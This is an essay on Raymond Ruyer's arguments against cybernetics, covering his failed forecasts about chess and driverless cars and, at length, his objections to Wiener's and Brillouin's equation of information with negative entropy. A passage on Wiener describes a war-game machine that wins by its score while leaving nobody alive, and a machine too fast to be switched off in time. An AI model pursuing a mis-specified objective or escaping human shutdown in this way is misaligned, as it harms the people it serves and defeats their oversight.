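Ruyer found it hard to imagine a machine succeeding at chess, crosswords or translation, as his translator Woodward reports in *Raymond Ruyer Test Drives a Tesla*. Wiener did better on chess. In 1964 he passed on the opinion of chess-playing friends that machines would reach master class in ten to twenty-five years, and a machine called Belle earned a master's rating in the United States in 1983. The same friends wrongly expected people to lose interest in the game. A program won the main American crossword tournament in 2021. The 1943 paper had given a Sanskrit–Mandarin dictionary as an example of something no machine could yet write, and machines can now write one.

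Ruyer was more cautious about cars. He described an automaton in which radar or photoelectric cells would control the steering and an acoustic device would control the speed, which is similar to how such cars work now. He found it difficult to conceive of a car whose driver need only press a button marked "Maximum speed according to the circumstances", but he allowed that technical progress might approach this "asymptotically", coming as close as you like without quite reaching it.

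In a 2023 article, Woodward imagines Ruyer at the wheel of a Tesla. Ruyer has to keep his hands on the wheel and his eyes on the road, because the car may brake for an obstacle that isn't there or miss a stop sign, and he is "disappointed, but not too surprised". But the Tesla is an easy case for Ruyer, because the company's own website, which Woodward quotes, said at the time that Autopilot was a driver-assistance system and did not make the car autonomous. Other companies were already running cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened such a taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by the spring of 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities. Its passengers name a destination and may then go to sleep, which is close to what Ruyer described with his button.

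Woodward does not think Ruyer's case rests on machines' ability to drive, and Ruyer's own car example supports this reading. Ruyer wrote that people who fear mechanization imagine cars will first steer themselves, then follow a programmed road while the owner stays at home. Later the cars will choose routes from the roads a guidebook marks as scenic, and finally they will explore and determine for themselves which roads are scenic. He called such fears "entirely childish".

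Partway through, that list moves from what machines can do to what they want. A car could find scenic roads today by applying image recognition and aesthetic criteria to its camera footage, but somebody would have to supply the criteria, and the car would be predicting what people enjoy. On Woodward's reading, Ruyer would have admitted defeat only if the car had gone out for a drive while he was at home, just for the fun of it. Better steering or route-finding brings a car no closer to that. This is Ruyer's strongest point, and none of the chess programs or taxis is a counterexample to it. But it shows only that a machine doesn't come to want anything by getting better at a task. To show that no machine could ever want anything, Ruyer has to go back to *survol*.

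Ruyer's failed forecasts still weaken his case. Programs can translate sentences and solve crosswords, so either they have themes or themes are unnecessary for much of what Ruyer thought only minds could do. If themes are unnecessary, it is harder to say what difference they make. Woodward reasonably keeps the claim about purposes and drops the forecasts, but no machine's performance could confirm or refute the remaining claim.

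### Who is in danger?

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a driver. Ruyer would say the difference is essential, because a purpose requires someone who wants the man dead, and the controls do not, even if the man may be in the same danger either way.

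Ruyer dismissed the fear that machines will acquire desires and replace us, assuring readers that "something transcendent, in man and beyond man, will always frame his industrial machines". Wiener's fear did not require the machine to desire anything. He had told cautionary tales about magic in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, and told them again in 1961 and 1964. In one, a couple wish on a monkey's paw for £200. A man from the factory then tells them that the machinery has killed their son and that the company would like to give them £200. In another, from Goethe, an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and can't remember the words that stop it.

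The moral, according to Wiener, is that automation, like magic, gives you exactly what you asked for, which may not be what you should have asked for. He worried that generals might train a learning machine on war games, with some score for winning, and then follow its advice in a real crisis. If the score didn't match what they cared about, following that advice could win the war by the machine's score and leave nobody alive.

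People often told Wiener that we can always turn the machine off. He answered that we would have to know when we had reached the danger point, and that having built the machine does not guarantee we will know. Samuel, for example, lost at checkers to the program he had written. A fast machine might also finish its task before anyone understood what it was doing.

Even if every step of Ruyer's argument is right, it doesn't help here. The broom has no purposes of its own. The sorcerer's apprentice gave it its task and is dissatisfied with the result, so he frames it at both ends, but he still nearly drowns. Ruyer seems to have assumed that being the source of a machine's purpose guarantees control of the machine. Woodward mentions some twenty driverless taxis that collected at one San Francisco intersection, although nobody wanted them there and the taxis had no purposes of their own.

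Ruyer's doctrine does help against one danger, that people will use machines to avoid responsibility. Wiener was harsh about "gadget worshipers", who like machines partly because a machine can take the blame. He compared them to a firing squad that has a few blank cartridges among the live ones, so that no soldier need think he fired a fatal shot. If Ruyer is right that a machine's purposes always belong to somebody, an official who acts on its output cannot claim that the machine decided. Ruyer's argument therefore supports a conclusion Wiener wanted, though Ruyer used it mainly to tell people not to worry.

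Wiener is not known to have replied directly to Ruyer. *God and Golem, Inc* draws partly on the Royaumont meeting where Bonsack criticised Ruyer, so Wiener may well have heard Ruyer's name. His nearest approach to an answer is a passage about philosophers and biochemists who had assured him that any analogy between life and the nonliving must be superficial. He accepts that it is dangerous to assert an analogy on too little evidence, but says it is equally dangerous to reject one without proving that it is inconsequential. He died in March 1964, a few years before Ruyer's revised edition appeared.

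## Ruyer's objection to treating information as negative entropy

In *Cybernetics*, Wiener equates information with the negative of entropy, the physicists' measure of disorder. If he is right, a telegram, an ice crystal and an embryo contain different amounts of the same physical quantity. But Ruyer thought that negative entropy, order and meaning were three different things.

### Wiener's equation and Shannon's sign

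Wiener's definition applies to a quantity x that somebody knows only roughly, such as the position of a ship. A curve f₁(x), called the probability density, is high over the likely values and low over the unlikely ones. The amount of information is

∫ [log₂ f₁(x)] f₁(x) dx

taken from minus infinity to infinity. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and every value in that range is equally likely. The density is then 1 throughout, the logarithm of 1 is 0, and the information is zero. If x lies within one particular eighth of the range, the density there is 8 and the integral gives 3 bits, because it takes three halvings to get from the whole range to an eighth of it. Wiener remarks that this amount is "the negative of the quantity usually defined as entropy".

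He admits that the result depends on the choice of x. Suppose somebody knows that a cube's edge is between 0 and 1 metre long, then learns that it is shorter than half a metre. She has gained 1 bit if the cube is measured by its edge, but 3 bits if it is measured by its volume, which must now be less than an eighth of a cubic metre. Wiener has to assume that one way of measuring the cube is the basic one.

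Shannon's formula has a minus sign where Wiener's has none. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so Shannon added the minus sign to make information a positive quantity, as Triclot explains in *Information et entropie*. Shannon's H measures how uncertain the message is before it arrives, while Wiener's integral measures how definite the situation is. When one of four equally likely messages arrives, Shannon's uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 0. With Wiener's sign, information rises from −2 bits to 0. The receiver gains 2 bits either way, and both men recognised that their definitions were equivalent.

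The choice of sign matters only to the question of what information is. Shannon called his measure of information, H, "entropy", and on his usage static is rich in information. In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, Wiener calls the information in a system a measure of its organization and the entropy a measure of its disorganization, so for him static contains little information. Ruyer's objection therefore applies much more to Wiener than to Shannon. Gagnon even thinks that Ruyer shared Wiener's basic intuition that information is a form that temporarily resists the disorder around it.

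### Brillouin's version

The formulas for entropy and information look alike, but they need not describe the same thing. Thermodynamic entropy is measured in joules per kelvin, whereas information is a count of yes-or-no choices. Physicists found a link between them in Maxwell's demon, an imaginary gatekeeper who sorts molecules. In 1929 Leo Szilard imagined a single molecule in a cylinder. The demon slides in a partition, finds out which half the molecule is in, and lets it push the partition back and lift a weight. If finding the molecule produced no entropy, the demon could repeat this forever and get unlimited work from the heat of the surroundings. To save the second law of thermodynamics, Szilard concluded that each measurement, which yields one bit, must produce at least k ln 2 of entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant.

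The French physicist Léon Brillouin explained, in articles from 1951 onwards and in a book of 1956, why Maxwell's demon cannot gain information without increasing entropy. The demon needs light to see a molecule, and producing or using light increases entropy. Brillouin called negative entropy "negentropy" and held that an observer always uses up some negentropy to obtain information.

Wiener and Brillouin thus both treat information as negative entropy, but Triclot shows that they mean nearly opposite things by it. Wiener believed that chance is part of the universe itself, so disorder exists whether or not anyone knows about it. For Brillouin, entropy measures what an observer does not know about the fine structure of a system. If somebody shakes a tray of coins under a cloth and then peeks, Brillouin would say the entropy falls because she now knows how the coins lie, whereas Wiener would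 say the coins are as disordered as before. Triclot traces the difference to an old dispute about whether probabilities describe the world or our knowledge of it, and concludes that the concept of information is an unstable mixture of the two.

This complicates any criticism of "negative entropy", since an objection to information as order may not touch information as knowledge.

### Quantity and quality

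Ruyer's most general objection was that negentropy is a quantity, whereas order and meaning are qualities. As Segall puts it in *Remembering the Human Microcosm in the Age of Mechanized Intelligence*, in most cases no measure can show that one system is "more ordered" than another. A librarian can arrange books by author or by subject, and it makes little sense to ask which arrangement is more ordered.

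A kilogram of water loses about 1,220 joules per kelvin of entropy when it freezes. *Bases and Lines of Force in Cybernetics*, a 1955 article in *Diogenes*, gives the conversion rate between entropy and information as k ln 2 for each unit of information. At that rate the ice has gained about 10²⁶ bits, vastly more than all the books ever written contain. The figure is correct as physics, but it shows that a large amount of negative entropy need not mean anything.

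Gagnon takes another example from the philosopher Michel Serres. A telephone rings during a party, and the ringing is noise to the people talking. Once the host answers it, their talk becomes the noise. Gagnon infers that nobody can define information without reference to value. This goes too far. Shannon's formula does require somebody to say which signal is the message, but it works once they have.

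Triclot points out that in Shannon's theory a single message has no quantity of information of its own, a limitation that matters more than the theory's neglect of meaning. The quantity belongs to the source and depends on the probabilities of all the messages it could produce. To measure the information in an organism, one must therefore first decide what else the organism might have been. Nothing in the organism determines that choice, just as nothing in the cube determines whether to measure its edge or its volume. Ruyer was right that there is no ready-made common scale.

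This does not rule out a measure of organization. Kenneth Denbigh, a British scientist whom Gagnon cites, proposed multiplying the number of connections in a structure by the number of different kinds of part. A watch with 100 different parts and 200 connections would score 20,000. Unlike negative entropy, this measure can increase in a closed system. But a crystal made of one kind of atom scores higher than the watch once it has more than 20,000 bonds, and a visible crystal has far more. Denbigh's failure is evidence for Ruyer's view, though someone may yet find a better measure.

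### Sender and receiver

A second objection starts from the difference between a message's sender and its receiver. A man telegraphs his parents that their new grandchild is a girl. They thought a boy about equally likely, so they gain roughly 1 bit. He already knew, so for him the message had a probability of 1 and carried no information. As Gagnon explains, Ruyer was struck that a message is more informative the more improbable it is to the receiver, while the sender sees it as simple and probable.

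Brillouin can accept this easily, because he treats information as relative to what an observer knows. It is more awkward for Wiener, because if information is the telegram's degree of organization, it should be the same at both ends of the wire. In his derivation, however, Wiener refers to what "we know" before and after a measurement, which fits Brillouin's account better than it fits Wiener's own introduction.

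Ruyer attributed this asymmetry between sender and receiver to the sender's grasp of a theme, which he thought made the message simple for the sender. But a message can be simple at the sender's end without a theme. Suppose a calculator prints the first thousand digits of π for someone who does not recognise them. The digits carry about 3,300 bits for him because he cannot predict them, but the calculator produces them by following a short rule. The asymmetry therefore does not require a mind at either end.

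### Crystals and organs

Defenders of Wiener could reply that local order is no mystery. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger had argued in *What Is Life?* (1944) that organisms feed on "negative entropy", and Wiener cited him. When water freezes in a freezer at −10 °C, the heat it gives up raises the entropy of the air by about 1,270 joules per kelvin. This is more than the 1,220 that the water loses, so total entropy increases, as the second law requires. An animal likewise stays ordered by passing disorder to its surroundings.

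Ruyer accepted this physics but said that it explained the wrong kind of order. Ice is uniform, and exchanging two of its molecules would change nothing. An eye and a liver differ, neither can replace the other, and each is useful to the animal because of what the rest of its body does. The entropy balance for a freezer shows that physics permits such an arrangement, but it does not explain why eyes exist.

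Schrödinger had partly anticipated this objection by suggesting that the material of heredity is an "aperiodic crystal", whose irregular structure could carry a code. Ruyer compared the stored programme of genetics to a book that everyone calls extremely interesting but "that no one has ever been able to read". By 1966 biologists had worked out how cells translate genes into proteins, so they could read part of the book. Getting from proteins to an animal is much harder. Segall quotes the philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson, who argues that the information needed to specify an organism is not all in the DNA and emerges as DNA interacts with the rest of the cell and the environment.

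Nicholson's account supports Ruyer's rejection of a complete plan in the genes, but Nicholson locates the missing information in cells and their surroundings, whereas Ruyer located it in themes outside space. A Darwinian can also agree that negative entropy does not explain eyes, but attribute them to natural selection. Ruyer's objection therefore refutes a claim about entropy but does not establish his alternative.

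The sixth chapter of Ruyer's book is titled "Negative Anti-chance and Positive Anti-chance", according to the contents list at the bookseller Schweitzer Online. The title suggests a contrast between keeping chance out, as an error-correcting code does, and producing something that chance would not produce. This reading would fit his argument about crystals and organs, but it is a guess based on the title alone. The more recent *Entropie, Neguentropie et Anti-entropie* (2022) similarly distinguishes negentropy from an "anti-entropy" that it introduces for biology. This suggests that others have seen a need for a second term, but it does not show what Ruyer meant by his.

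### Cards on a table

Ruyer's clearest examples come from his 1966 paper on reading. A pack of 52 cards can be in any of 52! orders, or about 8 × 10⁶⁷. Someone who knows only that the pack is well shuffled therefore lacks about 226 bits of information about its order, which is the base-2 logarithm of that number. Shuffling a new pack increases its disorder, as physics would lead us to expect. But if the cards lie face up on a table, Ruyer says, their order hardly matters, because he can pick out any card without turning his head and put the pack back in order whenever he likes. He concludes that the disorder on the table was never really disorder in his field of vision.

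The same is true of his library. He finds his books easily when they are messy, as long as he can see them, but may be unable to find them after a secretary has tidied them. *Bases and Lines of Force in Cybernetics* makes the same observation about intellectuals and their papers, so supporters of cybernetics had noticed it too.

The scrambled names of car makers in his intelligence test are a smaller case. The four letters of ROFD have 24 possible orders, so knowing the letters but not their order leaves 4.6 bits of uncertainty. TROENCI, with seven different letters, has 5,040 possible orders and about 12.3 bits. Ruyer says that he sees FORD in ROFD without trial and error. A very simple program can also avoid trial and error. It can sort the letters of ROFD alphabetically to get DFOR, then look up DFOR in a list of car makers indexed by their sorted letters, where it finds FORD.

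Ruyer concluded from these examples that the conscious field in which reading takes place does not obey "Carnot's principle", the second law of thermodynamics, or can at least escape it up to a point. He admitted that the escape has limits, since he would understand nothing if someone thoroughly mixed up the letters of a sentence.

### The price of looking

The simplest test of this conclusion is to turn the cards face down. Ruyer is just as conscious as before and still sees the whole table at once, but he can no longer sort the pack. The only difference is that light from the faces no longer reaches him. Seeing the faces was a physical measurement that supplied the 226 bits. A machine with a camera and an arm could also sort the face-up cards.

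The energy needed to obtain this information is easy to overlook because it is so small. At Brillouin's rate, 226 bits at room temperature require about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, less than the energy of two photons of green light. Lifting a single card by a centimetre takes several hundred trillion times as much. The lamp, the eye and the hand together therefore produce far more entropy than the sorting removes, so the second law is not violated.

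The French physicist Olivier Costa de Beauregard gave Brillouin's principle a general form that fits the cards well. Costa de Beauregard (1989), in *Veto thermodynamique contre les duplicateurs perpétuels de seconde espèce*, states that in an isolated system the sum

N + (ln 2)kI

cannot increase, where N is negentropy and I is information in bits. He regards information as having two faces. Somebody who acquires knowledge turns N into I, and somebody who uses knowledge to organize things turns I back into N. When Ruyer looks at the table, he is spending some of the lamp's negentropy on knowledge of the cards, and he spends that knowledge when he sorts them. This is close to Ruyer's own description of reading, which takes in order from the world and also puts order into it. Costa de Beauregard simply adds the bill.

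He calls his principle a very bold postulate, and two American physicists, Rolf Landauer and Charles Bennett, disputed part of it. They argued that information can in principle be copied without dissipating energy, but not erased. Costa de Beauregard replied that they had forgotten the energy needed to write the message in the first place. For example, punching a hole through ten sheets of a notepad takes ten times the energy of punching through one. Triclot sides with Landauer and Bennett, and thinks their work has made the old analogy between information and entropy largely obsolete. But their account does not help Ruyer either, because even if he can look at the cards without dissipating energy, he must dissipate some when he clears his memory for the next pack.

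Part of Ruyer's example survives this test. A new pack's factory order is no more improbable than any particular shuffled order, since each is one of 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible arrangements. The factory order looks orderly because we can describe it in a few words, by suit and then by rank. Some magicians memorise an order that looks random to the audience, and for them that pack is as well arranged as a new one. So order, in the sense that matters to someone using the cards, depends on what that person knows and wants to do. This is a good argument against Wiener's claim that information is a system's degree of organization. Brillouin can accept it, because he had made entropy depend on the observer from the start.

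### Chapouthier's defence and the second edition

Georges Chapouthier, a French biologist and philosopher, has defended Ruyer on the main point. According to Segall, who draws on the translators' introduction, Chapouthier considers the confusion of negentropy, order and information one of the chief errors of twentieth-century biology. He credits Ruyer with distinguishing the three and blames Brillouin in particular for conflating them.

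The defence is sound, but Triclot's comparison suggests that Chapouthier should have blamed Wiener rather than Brillouin. Brillouin's book is mostly about the entropy that measurements produce, and gives only a few pages near the end to the relation between entropy, information and organization. Wiener was the one who equated information with organization and applied the idea to enzymes and living things. Biologists who thought of an organism as a store of information were following Wiener, even if they took the word "negentropy" from Brillouin.

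Chapouthier fairly charges Ruyer with dualism for reserving information for conscious speakers, but this does not undermine the distinction that Chapouthier admires. Someone can hold that 10²⁶ bits in ice mean nothing without believing that meaning comes from outside space. The distinction also leaves open whether genes carry information. According to Gagnon, the biologist John Maynard Smith argued that they do, while others think it just as plausible that they do not.

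Ruyer's remark about the early universe, which he cut from the second edition, was also bad physics, because it denied that the order present at the start mattered later. Costa de Beauregard says that both heat engines and computers draw on a universal cascade of negentropy, which physicists trace back to the low entropy of the early universe. We don't know whether Ruyer cut the remark for this reason.

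Ruyer kept the distinction between quantity and order in the revision but gave it a new basis. In the dialogue he added at the end, as Gagnon summarises it, he complains that mechanistic cybernetics explains living organization by the random assembly of large numbers of parts, and so never explains how the first rough form of an organism gets its structure. He had made the same argument in the 1966 paper. Entropy is a statistical law about large numbers of molecules, and he thought that an organism, despite its size, has the kind of unity found in an atom and uses statistical laws within itself. This claim is more interesting than the one about the cards, but it does not exempt organisms from the second law, which physicists also apply to quantum systems.
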